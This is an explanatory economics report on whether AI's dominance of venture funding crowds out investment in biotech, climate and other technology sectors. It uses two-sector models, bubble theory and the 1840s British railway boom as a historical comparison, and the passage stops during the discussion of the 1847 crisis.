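# Whether AI Capital Booms Crowd Out Investment in Other Technology Sectors

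## What crowding out means and how money reaches startups

Crowding out occurs when an investment isn't made because another has taken the money, people or materials it needed. The term is best known from debates about government borrowing, which can raise interest rates and so discourage private firms from investing. The same reasoning applies between industries. When investors rush into one technology, companies working on others may find capital scarcer or more expensive. A boom can also bring new investors and customers to neighboring fields, which is called crowding in.

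AI has revived debate about crowding out in venture capital, the money that investors pay for stakes in young private companies. AI's share of American venture investment rose from 10.1% in 2015 to 65.4% in 2025, according to the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2026). Worldwide, the share was 64% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

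Observers of the same field disagree about how the AI boom affected other sectors. *Washington climate tech founders score funding as AI boom drains investor cash* (Stiffler, 2026) reported on a philanthropic effort that funded six young climate companies while investors' money went to data centers. Less than two weeks earlier, *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding* (McDonnell, 2026) had described data centers as a source of money for climate startups. In biotech, *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups* (Davis, 2026) reported the argument that technology companies' move into drug discovery could bring small drug developers new buyers, investors and customers.

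The two climate stories may both be right. The News International's *6 climate tech startups win funding as AI draws investors* (2026) described climate money moving toward technologies that supply data centers, with hardware and materials companies under the most funding pressure. A maker of grid equipment can gain from the AI boom in the same year that a maker of bio-based resins loses from it, and both are counted in the same "climate technology" total.

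### Shares, amounts and the world without the boom

A boom crowds out investment in another sector if that investment is lower than it would have been in an otherwise identical world without the boom. Economists call that world the counterfactual, and because nobody can observe it, they have to estimate what investment would have been.

Suppose that in one year investors put $80 million into software startups and $20 million into battery startups. The next year software booms and receives $176 million, while batteries receive $24 million. The battery share of investment has dropped from 20% to 12%, but battery startups receive a fifth more money than the year before.

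Whether the boom hurt battery startups depends on how much they would have raised in the second year without it, which neither number shows. Suppose that without the boom, software would have drawn $96 million that year, so the boom added $80 million.

| Battery funding without the boom | Battery funding with the boom | Effect of the boom | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 million | $24 million | $8 million crowded out | 0.10 |
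| $24 million | $24 million | none | 0 |
| $20 million | $24 million | $4 million crowded in | −0.05 |

The displacement rate is the number of dollars lost to other sectors for each extra dollar invested in the booming one. If *N* stands for investment in the other sectors and *B* for investment in the booming sector, then

displacement rate = (*N* without boom − *N* with boom) ÷ (*B* with boom − *B* without boom).

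At a rate of 1, every extra dollar for software is a dollar less for batteries, while at a rate of 0 batteries lose nothing. Two of the four quantities in the formula describe what would have happened without the boom, which nobody can observe, so honest estimates of the rate have wide margins of error. A fall in battery funding doesn't prove crowding out, whether it is measured in dollars or as a share of the total. If battery funding had dropped to $15 million, it might have dropped that far anyway after a run of failed companies.

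American life sciences received 11.6% of venture investment in 2025, their lowest share on record, but the amount, $37.3 billion, was in line with 2019 to 2024 and well above earlier years. NVCA called the low share "largely a denominator effect", meaning that total venture investment had grown while life sciences investment had not shrunk. It also calculated that without AI mega-rounds (private financings of $100 million or more), the life sciences share would be roughly 20%, close to its historical average. This is a good answer to concerns based on the share alone, but it does not rule out crowding out. The calculation assumes that none of the mega-round money would otherwise have gone to life sciences, which is the point in dispute.

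### From pension fund to startup and back

Most venture capitalists invest other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions join a fund as limited partners, and the venture firm that runs it, the general partner, chooses which companies to back. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes the usual vehicle as a closed-end fund with a ten-year life.

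If a pension fund commits $10 million to such a fund, it hands over little at first. The general partner draws the money down over three to five years as it finds companies to back. Investors also fund the companies in rounds, so they can see results before investing more. For example, a small first round might pay for laboratory work, and if the result disappoints, the investors can decline to fund the next stage. Early investors often count on others with bigger funds to pay for the later rounds.

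If a company does well, the fund exits through a stock market listing or a sale to a larger company. These exits usually come seven to ten years after the investment. The general partner returns the proceeds to the pension fund as a distribution rather than reinvesting them. The pension fund must then decide whether to commit the cash to another venture fund, and to which one.

The supply of venture money is slow to change. Gompers and Lerner (2003), in *Short-Term America Revisited*, describe an endowment that wants more venture capital in its portfolio. Venture firms raise a new fund only every two or three years, so the endowment has to wait. Its preferred firms may then turn away some of its money, because venture investors learn by apprenticeship and a partnership has trouble growing quickly. The endowment needs a long time to vet unfamiliar firms. Once it commits money, general partners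 draw it down over several years.

Investors take just as long to reduce their investment in venture capital as to increase it. After the stock market fell in 1987, many wanted to invest less in venture capital, but the flow into venture funds kept rising until the last quarter of 1989. Gompers and Lerner therefore draw the short-run supply of venture capital as a vertical line, meaning the quantity is fixed whatever the return.

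Some of the rigidity works against what limited partners want. In a hot market, when venture investment is unusually high, they would like to own more of it, but exits send them cash and shrink their holdings. In a cold market, they get little cash back while general partners keep calling old commitments. Janeway and colleagues add the example of a pension fund with 15% of its portfolio in venture capital. If its ordinary shares fall while the recorded value of its venture stakes barely changes, venture capital's share of the portfolio rises above target, and the fund may hold back new commitments for reasons unrelated to startups.

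Venture firms can loosen this constraint in two ways. First, general partners can draw on dry powder, the committed money they have not yet invested. In the United States it came to $299.3 billion at the end of 2025, about 0.9 years of investment at that year's pace, so firms can invest faster for a while. Second, they can change what they invest in. Janeway and colleagues note that established firms in particular can shift a fund toward sectors with better opportunities. Within any one year, then, the total held by venture funds is fairly fixed, but firms can change how it is divided between sectors. These are the conditions under which one sector's gain is most likely to be another's loss.

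A fund that invests only in biotech or only in climate technology is less free to move money into other sectors. A boom in another sector probably affects it later, when its partners try to raise their next fund. Climate funds may be at that point now. Their fundraising was on track for its worst year since 2015, even as capital poured into the technologies they back (Rozmaryn, 2026, *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015*). Commitments to a sector's specialist funds and investment in its companies can evidently move in opposite directions.

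### The pools of money

Reports on "AI investment" often add venture funding to other sources of capital. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cautions that venture investment, corporate capital expenditure, public research funding and total fixed-capital formation are separate statistical categories, and that mixing them may exaggerate how exceptional AI investment is. Mixing them is an even bigger problem when studying crowding out, because AI investment takes money away from a biotech company only if the investor might otherwise have put it into biotech.

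| Pool | Who decides | Plausible source for a young biotech or climate company? |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funds | General partners | Yes, and the usual one before a company has revenue |
| Corporate investors | Companies that buy stakes in startups | Sometimes, if the startup's product suits the investor's business |
| Sovereign funds, hedge funds and endowments that invest directly | Their own managers | Yes, mainly in large, late rounds |
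| Public shares | Stock market investors | Yes, once the company is ready to list |
| Debt | Banks, bondholders, private lenders | Rarely for a laboratory; often for a plant with proven technology and signed customers |
| Capital expenditure of large technology companies | Their executives | Hardly ever directly; sometimes as a customer |

The headline figures combine the first three pools. In 2025 investors put $320 billion into American venture-backed companies, while American venture funds raised only $67 billion. Venture funds' uninvested capital stayed roughly flat over the year, so drawing it down did not cover the difference. According to NVCA, the main reason for the gap is that a quarter to a third of the money invested that year came from hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds, endowments and corporations, and was not counted as venture capital.

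Corporate investors put 82% of their venture dollars into AI, but much of that money would never have gone to a vaccine startup. NVCA describes cloud computing companies investing in AI laboratories, which then spend much of the money on the investor's own computing services. It cites industry estimates that up to 30% of AI deal value involves some version of this arrangement. This circular spending inflates AI's share of venture investment without reducing the money available to other sectors.

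Sovereign money is harder to classify. Sovereign funds put an estimated $25 billion into the largest American deals of 2025. NVCA points out that a decade earlier the same capital might have gone into venture funds, whose general partners could have spread it across many fields. When a state fund buys a stake in an AI laboratory instead of backing a venture firm, other sectors may therefore receive less money, even though no venture firm has changed its view of those sectors.

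Investors traded about $106 billion of existing startup shares in 2025, but that money went to the selling shareholders, not to the companies. Such sales help finance startups only indirectly, by giving limited partners money to commit to funds again.

Capital expenditure is the pool of money least directly connected to startup funding. A technology company that cancelled a data center would be more likely to borrow less or pay its shareholders more than to fund a gene therapy. Its spending still affects other sectors, because it buys power and equipment from some of them and competes with others for engineers, grid connections and credit. Marciniak calls this an opportunity cost, since resources used for AI are not available for other uses at the same time, but cautions that this does not mean each AI project displaces a demonstrably better one.

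### Rival explanations

A sector's funding could fall during the AI boom for reasons other than crowding out, including higher interest rates, policy changes, poor past returns, closed exits and the relabelling of companies as AI. A test of crowding out has to account for all of them.

Interest rates are the most general influence on startup funding. A biotech investor may wait ten years for a payoff. When safe bonds pay more, limited partners raise their required return, the lowest expected return at which they will fund a project, and fewer startups can meet it. Low rates also explain why funding was so high before it fell. American venture funds raised $485 billion from 2020 to 2022, or about $162 billion a year, compared with $44 billion to $70 billion a year from 2017 to 2019. NVCA regards the low-rate years as the anomaly and the $67 billion raised in 2025 as a return to normal. A sector's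 decline since its 2021 peak therefore partly reflects the end of near-zero rates. The first-quarter edition of the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reports that Wall Street forecasters, who had once expected several rate cuts in 2026, no longer expected any.

Policy changes in the same years would have altered funding for clean energy and drug development even without an AI boom. In 2025 Congress scaled back several American clean-energy incentives, although it kept the core tax credits for domestic manufacturing in modified form. The administration also pursued pricing agreements with drug companies, which directly affect how much investors can expect a new medicine to earn.

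Poor returns reduce a field's funding after a long delay. Limited partners commit money for the next decade based largely on returns from the last one, and this year's returns mostly reflect investments made seven to ten years ago. A field whose previous generation of companies lost money can therefore lose its backers just as AI takes off, even if the two events are unrelated.

When venture funds can't sell their stakes in startups, their limited partners get less cash back to invest in new funds. From 2021 through 2024, limited partners paid about $160 billion more into American venture funds than they got back. Didymus (2026), in *Private capital fundraising nears fifth straight annual decline*, reported that limited partners across private capital were short of cash and concentrating on funds of $1 billion or more. A fifth straight decline in 2026 would mean that fundraising began falling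 in 2022, and ChatGPT, which set off the current AI boom, was released only at the end of that year.

Exits depend partly on AI, however. NVCA argues that each very large private round lets a company put off its exit, which delays distributions to limited partners and then their new commitments. NVCA (2026) counted only 18 public listings in the third quarter of 2026, while American venture investment was at record levels for the year. If AI companies stay private because AI investors keep funding them, the boom is causing part of the shortage of exits, and a study that treats the shortage as a wholly separate cause will understate crowding out.

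Relabelling can make funding appear to move between sectors when no company has lost any. International Business Times lists the breadth of the AI label among the ways the boom affects other startups. Suppose a database moves a drug developer that uses machine learning to choose its molecules from "biotech" to "AI". The biotech total falls and the AI total rises by the same amount, which looks exactly like a displacement rate of 1. Researchers can detect this only by checking individual companies, or by counting such companies in both sectors and accepting shares that add up to more than 100%.

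## How a boom in one sector can shrink or enlarge another

An AI boom reduces funding for other startups only if investors divert money from them to AI companies. How much they divert depends largely on how much new money the boom draws into venture capital. That may be almost none in the first year and a great deal by the fifth.

### Returns rise first, then the money arrives

Gompers and Lerner treat venture capital as a market in which investors supply money, startups demand it, and the price is the return investors expect. When the expected return is higher, investors offer more money, but fewer startups have projects good enough to earn that return.

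When a technology such as the transistor or the internet arrives, many more startups can offer any given return, and demand for venture money jumps. Supply stays almost fixed for months or years, so returns rise before total investment does. As limited partners commit more money, returns fall but settle above their original level.

Gompers and Lerner contrast venture capital with snack foods, whose makers see sales data daily and restock the shelves every few days. Venture investors get much poorer information. General partners tend to report cautious values for their companies until those companies go public or are sold, so it took most institutions years to notice how well internet investments were doing in the mid-1990s. Many venture capitalists at the time expected the growing supply of money to depress returns, but returns rose because good opportunities multiplied faster than credible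 venture firms.

This account covers venture capital as a whole, but it implies crowding out when the market contains two sectors. Suppose investors require an expected return of 20%, and an AI breakthrough raises that to 30%. A battery company with an expected return of 25% could have raised money before the breakthrough but can't afterwards, although nothing about batteries has changed.

Once supply does respond, it often overshoots. One reason is that high share prices mislead investors, who seem to value each company in a hot sector as if it had no competitors. Venture capitalists backed 19 disk drive companies in the early 1980s, making two-thirds of those investments in 1982 and 1983. Between October 1983 and December 1984, the average listed disk drive company lost 68% of its value. Venture firms also underestimate the problems caused by their own growth. To invest more money with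 the same number of partners, they write larger checks up front, which weakens their control over companies, and share fewer deals with other firms, which deprives them of a second opinion.

An oversupply of venture money lowers the return investors require, so a battery company might find it easier to raise money late in a boom than early on. That assumes general partners will invest the extra money outside the hot sector, which they may have promised their limited partners not to do. After the boom, investors can retreat from venture capital altogether, leaving promising companies in every field without money. The effect of one boom on other sectors may therefore change direction more than once.

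### A model with two sectors

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it makes clear what the displacement rate depends on. It divides venture investment into AI and everything else. Let *N* be investment in the other sectors, and let *r* be the expected return on the weakest project there that still gets money. Investors fund the best projects first, so *r* falls as *N* grows:

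*r* = *a* − *bN*

Here *a* is the return on the very best project, and *b* measures how quickly returns decline. Let *A* be investment in AI. Total investment has to equal the money that investors supply, which is a fixed amount *F* plus *s* for each unit of *r*:

*N* + *A* = *F* + *sr*

Replacing *r* with *a* − *bN* and solving for *N* gives

*N* = (*F* + *sa* − *A*) ÷ (1 + *sb*)

Each extra dollar of AI investment therefore lowers *N* by 1 ÷ (1 + *sb*) dollars:

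displacement rate = 1 ÷ (1 + *sb*)

The loss is usually less than a dollar because new money replaces part of it. When AI takes money from the weakest projects in other sectors, the weakest project that still gets funded has a higher return, so *r* rises. The higher return attracts new money into venture capital, and some of it goes to those sectors.

Suppose AI investment grows by $10 billion, and *b* is half a percentage point for each billion dollars.

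| New money per percentage point of return (*s*) | *sb* | Rise in required return | New money attracted | Loss to other sectors | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 points | none | $10 billion | 1 |
| $2 billion | 1 | 2.5 points | $5 billion | $5 billion | 0.50 |
| $8 billion | 4 | 1 point | $8 billion | $2 billion | 0.20 |

When *s* is zero, other sectors lose a full dollar for every dollar AI gains. When *sb* is 4, they lose 20 cents.

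The model also assumes that all AI money comes from the shared pool. Some of it doesn't, as when a cloud computing company invests in an AI laboratory that rents computers from it. If a fraction *e* of the boom is money that would never have gone to other startups, the displacement rate falls to (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *sb*). If half the money is of that kind and *sb* is 4, other sectors lose 10 cents for each dollar invested in AI.

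The vertical supply line that Gompers and Lerner draw for the short run corresponds to *s* = 0. In an earlier paper, *What Drives Venture Capital Fundraising?* (1998), they argued that supply is very responsive in the longer run, because investors can get a similar mix of risk and return from other securities. If those substitutes were perfect, even a tiny rise in the return on venture capital would attract unlimited money, and the displacement rate would be zero. They think tax differences between investors make supply somewhat less responsive than that. This is a theoretical argument, not an estimate of *s*, and it holds only if institutions are free to move their money. Before 1979 many American pension funds avoided venture capital, however high the return, because regulators might have judged it imprudent.

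The displacement rate is therefore probably close to 1 in the first year or two of a boom and much lower after several years. People who disagree about crowding out may have different periods in mind, or different pools of money. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, West (2026) argued that AI spending was pulling capital away from other productive sectors and that this would affect manufacturing severely. Two months later, Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs analysis that found crowding out to be real but smaller than one might expect. Goldman's economists looked at business investment across the whole economy, where companies can also borrow, although the boom may raise the interest rates they face. Crowding out could be small by that measure and still be large among venture-backed startups.

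The model also suggests using returns to tell crowding out from a sector's own decline. If AI takes money from biotech, biotech investment falls and the return on the last biotech project funded rises. If biotech's prospects worsen (a lower *a* in the model), investment and the return both fall. Researchers can't observe expected returns on venture investments, and actual returns become clear only many years later, but prices can sometimes serve as a rough substitute. Crowding out should force biotech founders to give up larger stakes for the same money even when their science is going well, though a rise in interest rates would do the same.

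### When a boom helps its neighbors

So far AI has only competed with other sectors for money. It may also make their projects more profitable, for instance by helping a drug developer find molecules faster or by giving a maker of grid equipment a large new customer. Suppose each dollar of AI investment raises returns elsewhere by *g*:

*r* = *a* − *bN* + *gA*

Solving for *N* as before, the effect of one more AI dollar on investment in other sectors is

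d*N*/d*A* = (*gs* − 1) ÷ (1 + *sb*)

Each dollar invested in AI takes one dollar from the pool available to other sectors, which is the −1 term. The spillover also raises returns in those sectors by *g*, and investors add *s* dollars for each unit of increased return, bringing in *gs* dollars. Other sectors therefore gain investment, or are crowded in, only if *gs* is above 1.

If *s* is $8 billion per percentage point, the break-even spillover is 0.125 percentage points per billion dollars of AI investment. With a spillover of 0.2 points per billion, the $10 billion boom raises investment elsewhere by $1.2 billion. With a spillover of 0.05 points per billion, the boom lowers it by $1.2 billion, compared with $2 billion if there were no spillover.

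A useful technology can therefore still crowd out investment in the sectors it helps. If *s* is zero, the displacement rate is 1 whatever the value of *g*, because investors can't supply more money, even for better projects. Crowding in is more likely late in a boom, when supply has had time to respond and AI tools have had time to improve.

A spillover to one sector can hurt another. Suppose AI data centers raise returns in grid equipment but do nothing for bio-based resins. Grid companies then compete with AI companies for venture money, which further raises the return investors require. Resin makers lose more investment than they would have if AI had helped no other sector. Total investment outside AI can rise even while some sectors shrink.

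The best evidence that venture investment has large spillovers comes from patents. In *Measuring the Spillovers of Venture Capital*, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2015) studied 1,130 venture-backed American startups and 1,230 established companies from 1979 to 1999. They estimated that a dollar of venture capital did at least nine times as much to increase other companies' patenting as a dollar of corporate research. General technical progress could raise both venture investment and patenting, so Schnitzer and Watzinger relied on changes in venture investment predicted by buyout funds' earlier fundraising.

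This supports a positive *g*, but it doesn't show whether *gs* is above 1. A company can learn from a startup and file more patents without becoming a better investment, especially if its rivals learn the same things. The spillovers were also weaker in industries such as drugs, where a few patents are enough to protect a product well. Other companies may also learn less from a dollar that an AI laboratory spends on renting computers than from a dollar that a startup spent on research in the 1990s.

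### Partners, engineers and Dutch disease

In the model, money is the only scarce resource, but venture partners' time is also limited. They have to vet a startup before investing and monitor it afterwards. If a firm's partners are busy with AI companies, more money from limited partners won't give them time to hear a biotech founder's pitch.

Booms also strain relations inside venture firms that cover several fields. Gompers and Lerner describe firms where the life science or information technology partners came to believe that the other group was getting too much of the reward. In August 1999 two established firms, Institutional Venture Partners and Brentwood Venture Capital, announced plans for their health care partners to form one new firm and their technology partners another, Redpoint Ventures. According to press reports, the main cause was that some technology partners felt their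 excellent results had gone unrecognized. Such a split makes it harder to move money between fields, which could protect health care companies during the next technology boom. But it also leaves the health care partners to raise money on their own record.

Startups compete for engineers and scientists too. In hot sectors, Gompers and Lerner saw intense bidding wars for technical talent and frequent defections between companies. A startup in a quieter field that needs the same people has to match the pay or do without them. Major AI companies committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment in 2025, and specialized labor was among the targets of that spending, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog. The blog also reported that such spending was adding to cost pressures across the economy.

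Economists have studied this kind of competition mainly in countries with oil, gas or minerals. When a boom in one export industry squeezes others, they call it Dutch disease, after the effect of natural gas on manufacturing in the Netherlands. Corden and Neary set out the standard theory in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy* (1982). They model a small country that produces energy, manufactured goods and services. World markets set the prices of energy and manufactured goods, while the price of services depends on demand at home.

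Suppose a new technology makes the energy industry more productive. Energy companies can pay higher wages, so workers leave factories and service businesses to join them. Corden and Neary call this the resource-movement effect. The boom also raises incomes, and people spend part of the increase on services. The price of services rises, so service businesses can hire workers away from factories as well. This is the spending effect. Factories have to pay the higher wages but can't raise their prices, because they compete with foreign producers.

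If workers are the only resource that can move between industries, both effects shrink manufacturing. Services can grow or shrink, since they lose workers to energy but gain customers. An energy industry that employs few people still harms manufacturing through the spending effect, which Corden and Neary thought was the main effect in Britain after the discovery of North Sea oil. If capital can also move between industries, manufacturing doesn't always shrink.

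The theory also applies to booms outside natural resources. Corden and Neary apply it to places where advanced industries displaced older ones, such as Ireland, Japan and Switzerland. In an AI boom, a biotech company in San Francisco is in a similar position to those older industries. AI companies may hire its data scientists, which is the resource-movement effect. AI employees may also spend their new wealth on housing and restaurants, and as living costs rise, the biotech company has to pay its remaining staff more. It can't pass these costs on, because the AI boom doesn't raise the price of its drug. Economists have tried to measure such effects in regions with resource booms.

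Higher costs can hide crowding out in the funding data. For example, if a biotech company spends all its funding on salaries, and salaries rise by 20% while its funding rises by 10%, it can afford about 8% less research.

Corden and Neary's model also shows that displacement isn't necessarily a loss to society. They assume that everyone who wants a job has one and that prices reflect true costs. Under those assumptions, the boom makes the country as a whole better off even as manufacturing contracts. Displacement does more harm if the shrinking sector produces benefits that its investors can't capture, such as knowledge that spreads to other companies.

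### Bubbles that absorb savings

A boom may also be partly a bubble, meaning that investors pay more for an asset than its future income is worth. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) examined the AI boom with several methods and concluded that no single test can settle whether AI is a bubble. The risk may also lie in one layer of the industry, such as chips, data centers or applications. The channels described so far do not require a bubble, because a boom in fairly priced assets still competes with other sectors for money. But a bubble changes how much money is available to those sectors, and economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether the amount rises or falls.

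*Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* (Tirole, 1985) gives the classic case for crowding out. In its model, people work and save when young, then live off their savings when old. They can save by investing in productive capital, such as machines, or by buying a bubble, an asset that produces nothing and has value only because someone will buy it later. If the young save $100 and spend $20 of it on the bubble, only $80 goes into machines. The old people who sold them the bubble spend the $20 on consumption. With fewer machines, each one earns more, so interest rates rise.

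Tirole's bubbles can last only in an economy that would, without them, grow faster than its interest rate. They pay no income, so people will hold them only if their price grows as fast as the interest rate. If that rate is above the economy's growth rate, a bubble eventually costs more than the young can save, and anyone who foresees this won't buy it. Where growth would exceed the interest rate, people have built so much capital that maintaining it costs more than it yields. The bubble crowds out wasteful investment, and a large enough one makes the economy efficient.

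Later work qualifies this result. In *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* (1992), Grossman and Yanagawa let productivity growth depend on what people invest in, rather than treating it as fixed in advance. In their model, a bubble slows growth and leaves every generation born after it worse off. In *Long-Run Behavior of Equilibrium in Tirole (1985)’s Model with Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025), Pham and Toda found gaps in Tirole's proofs for overvalued assets that pay dividends, as company shares can, but confirmed his main insight for assets that pay no dividends.

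### Bubbles that finance investment

Tirole's model has trouble explaining actual booms. In the United States in the late 1990s and Japan in the late 1980s, investment sped up as asset prices soared and slowed when they collapsed. Martin and Ventura (2011), in *Economic Growth with Bubbles*, explained this by changing two of his assumptions. First, their bubbles appear and collapse at random as investors' mood shifts, whereas Tirole's exist from the beginning and never burst. Second, Tirole assumed that financial markets work perfectly, so people with poor projects lend their savings to people with good ones. Martin and Ventura assumed that borrowers can't credibly promise to repay, which makes such loans impossible. Savers with poor projects then have to invest in them anyway, while people with good projects run short of money.

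A bubble can get around the failure of the loan market. Suppose a productive entrepreneur starts a company whose shares trade above their true value. She can sell some of the shares to a saver with a poor project and put the money into her good one, without promising to repay anyone. In Martin and Ventura's model, bubbles also draw money out of unproductive investments before productive ones.

Suppose a dollar creates one unit of capital in a good project and δ units in a poor one, where δ is less than 1. As long as the bubble is small enough for savers with poor projects to buy all of it,

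change in capital = (1 − δ) × new bubbles sold by productive entrepreneurs − δ × old bubbles

When investors buy newly created bubble assets, each dollar moves from a poor project, where it would have created δ units of capital, to a good one, where it creates one unit. The economy gains 1 − δ units of capital. When investors buy existing bubble assets, each dollar goes to a retired person who spends it, so the economy loses the δ units of capital that the buyer would otherwise have created.

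With δ at 0.5, $30 million of new bubbles and $20 million of old ones, the gain is 15 million units of capital and the loss is 10 million, so capital grows by 5 million. If financial markets work perfectly, everyone's savings reach the good projects, so δ is 1. There is then no gain, and capital falls by 20 million units, consistent with Tirole's result. Whether a bubble crowds investment in or out depends largely on how badly financial markets were working before it appeared.

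Young technology companies fit Martin and Ventura's assumption fairly well, since few of them can borrow. Established companies also appear to invest more when their assets rise in price. In a study that Martin and Ventura cite, American corporations invested an extra six cents for each dollar their real estate gained in value. But those companies owned the real estate that gained value. An AI bubble makes it easier for AI companies to raise money, which doesn't by itself help a vaccine startup.

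Martin and Ventura (2018), in *The Macroeconomics of Rational Bubbles*, model a bubble that attaches to one kind of investment, which they note often seems to happen with housing or high technology. Entrepreneurs in the model can invest in a high-quality sector or in a low-quality one that earns less than the market interest rate but attracts a bubble. They can then borrow against the bubble to invest in the high-quality sector. If a dollar invested in the low-quality sector brings in more than a dollar of new financing, it crowds in high-quality investment.

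This works best when the low-quality sector earns nothing. Entrepreneurs then invest in it only as long as the bubble pays for the investment. If the sector also earns some real income, they keep investing past that point, and the extra money comes out of better projects. A bubble in a mediocre but profitable business is therefore more likely to crowd out other investment than a bubble in one that earns nothing. AI may not be low-quality in this sense, since much of the investment in it could earn more than the market interest rate.

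In other models, too, the effect can go either way. *Sectoral bubbles, misallocation, and endogenous growth* (Miao and Wang, 2014) studies a bubble in one of two sectors. The bubble eases credit, which makes investment more efficient, but it also pulls capital into that sector. *Bubbly Liquidity* (Farhi and Tirole, 2011) concludes that the effect depends on liquidity, meaning assets that companies can readily turn into cash. In its model, bubbles crowd investment in when liquidity is abundant and crowd it out when liquidity is scarce.

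In the 2018 model, the people who own the bubble also choose among the other projects. The AI boom lacks that direct link. For a rise in AI valuations to finance biotech, AI shareholders have to sell their shares or borrow against them, and then they or their limited partners have to invest the money in biotech. Few AI companies have listed, so much of the gain is unrealized, but each new AI financing round takes cash from investors immediately. Sales of existing shares and a wave of stock market listings would strengthen the crowding-in channel, unless the buyers raised the money by selling biotech shares.

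A bubble that helps investment at first can later hold it back. New bubbles bring their creators money, but a year later other investors have to buy them. Unless the buyers are foreign, those purchases use up savings that could have gone into new projects. Martin and Ventura show that this can weaken an expansion, or even turn it into a contraction, before the bubble bursts. In their model, the recession is milder when more of the bubble disappears in the burst, because savers no longer have to spend money to sustain it.

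## What earlier technology booms did to other sectors

In theory, a boom can reduce or increase investment in other sectors, depending largely on how fast new money arrives. Three past booms give some idea of how fast it arrives in practice. Writers have claimed that Britain's railway boom of the 1840s and the internet and telecom boom of 1998 to 2000 drained money from other businesses. The first clean-technology boom may have ended because money went to software instead.

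### Railways in the 1840s

British railway companies invested £5 million in 1844 and £43.9 million in 1847. The 1847 figure was 7.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), about half of all investment in the country, and nearly as much as the national government's budget. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, puts the equivalent for the United States in 2009 at about $1.1 trillion. Private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, supplied nearly all of the money.

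Investors paid for railway shares in installments, so most of the spending came after share prices had peaked. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives typical terms, under which a buyer of a £20 share paid £1 at first and the company called for the rest as it built the line. Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845 but construction peaked in 1847, so early buyers had to find most of the cash while their shares were losing value. The socialist writer Hyndman recorded a single month in which British and foreign railways called for £5.2 million, more than British railways had invested in all of 1844.

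Some railway shareholders paid calls, the instalments due on their shares, with money from their own businesses. A historian quoted on The Victorian Web describes a new class of small investors who offered the railways their savings, "or even the working capital from their businesses". A draper who paid a call with money he needed to restock his shop would have reduced investment in his own business by the same amount.

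Critics expected the same thing on a national scale, as Odlyzko recounts. In July 1845 The Times asked where the money for the new railway lines would come from, and it later warned that the country also lacked the labor and materials. James Wilson, the founder of The Economist, estimated that Britain generated about £60 million a year for new investment of every kind. He argued that trying to invest more would raise wages, prices, imports and interest rates. James Morrison, a merchant banker and member of Parliament, warned most directly that railways would crowd out other investment. He argued that railway companies could offer more for capital than other borrowers, which would push up interest rates, and asked, "how were the manufacturers of the country to go on?"

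Supporters of Britain's railway boom replied that the money spent on railways stayed in the economy, because contractors paid it to laborers and brickmakers, who spent it again. Britain was also coming out of a long depression, with idle savings and workers. This argument holds while those resources remain idle. Once every bricklayer has a job, a railway can hire more only by taking them from other builders. At the peak, the railways' construction workforce was about twice the size of the British Army.

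Odlyzko's figures allow a rough check on who was right, since subtracting railway investment from the national total leaves investment in everything else.

| Year | Railway investment | All other investment | Other investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | £11 million | £45 million | 8.2% |
| 1840 | £10 million | £45 million | 8.9% |
| 1844 | £5 million | £25 million | 4.9% |
| 1845 | £13 million | £33 million | 6.1% |
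| 1846 | £30 million | £39 million | 6.7% |
| 1847 | £44 million | £44 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | £33 million | £38 million | 6.5% |
| 1850 | £13 million | £34 million | 6.3% |
| 1853 | £10 million | £49 million | 7.6% |

Investment outside the railways rose by about three-quarters between 1844 and 1847. Wholesale prices rose by a fifth over the same years, so the real increase was nearly a half. Total investment reached £88 million in 1847, well above Wilson's £60 million, so the money available for investment was not fixed, at least over three years.

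That doesn't rule out crowding out, because other investment was in a slump in 1844. It had been £45 million in 1839, and by 1847 it had only just returned to that level, in an economy a tenth larger. If it had recovered to its 1839 share of GDP without the railway boom, it would have been about £50 million in 1847, which implies that the boom displaced £5 million or £6 million. Railway investment had risen by £39 million since 1844, so the displacement rate was roughly 0.14. Using the 1840 share instead gives 0.24. Both estimates depend on a guess about what would have happened without the boom, and GDP itself might have been smaller without the railways. But a rate near 1 would require a much more optimistic guess about the rest of the economy.

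Mitchell (1964), in *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth*, also thought that only part of the money came from other investment. Some came from new savings, mainly by people anxious in 1845 not to miss a good thing, and some from funds that investors brought home from overseas. The rest came from a fall in other investment. Mitchell thought this fall was probably mostly in inventories, the stocks of goods that merchants and manufacturers hold, as in the draper's case. If the national totals cover only lasting assets such as buildings and ships, they would exclude this fall, and the true displacement rate would be higher than the estimates above.

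The totals also combine sectors that gained from the boom with sectors that lost. Railway builders bought iron, bricks and coal, so an iron producer had good reason to expand in the same year that a cotton manufacturer was paying more for credit.

### Did the railways cause the crisis of 1847?

Britain had one of the worst financial crises in its history in 1847, the peak year of railway construction. Hyndman thought a crisis was bound to follow once investors had sunk so much capital in projects that would be slow to earn a return. If he was right, the railways did far more damage to trade and manufacturing than the investment figures suggest.

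The best rival explanation for the 1847 crisis is the failure of the 1846 harvests in England and Ireland. According to a New York Fed history of the crisis, merchants imported grain, and gold drained out of the Bank of England to pay for it. The Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank to back new notes with gold or government debt, so the Bank raised interest rates and restricted its lending. Many merchants had also agreed to buy grain later at high prices. When the 1847 harvest looked good, grain prices fell, and more than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September. Runs on banks followed in October.

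The way the panic ended favors this explanation. In late October the government allowed the Bank to issue notes without gold backing, and by December interest rates were well below their panic levels. Yet railway companies invested £33 million in 1848, more than they had in 1846. If calls on railway shares had been the main cause of the credit shortage, the shortage should have continued.

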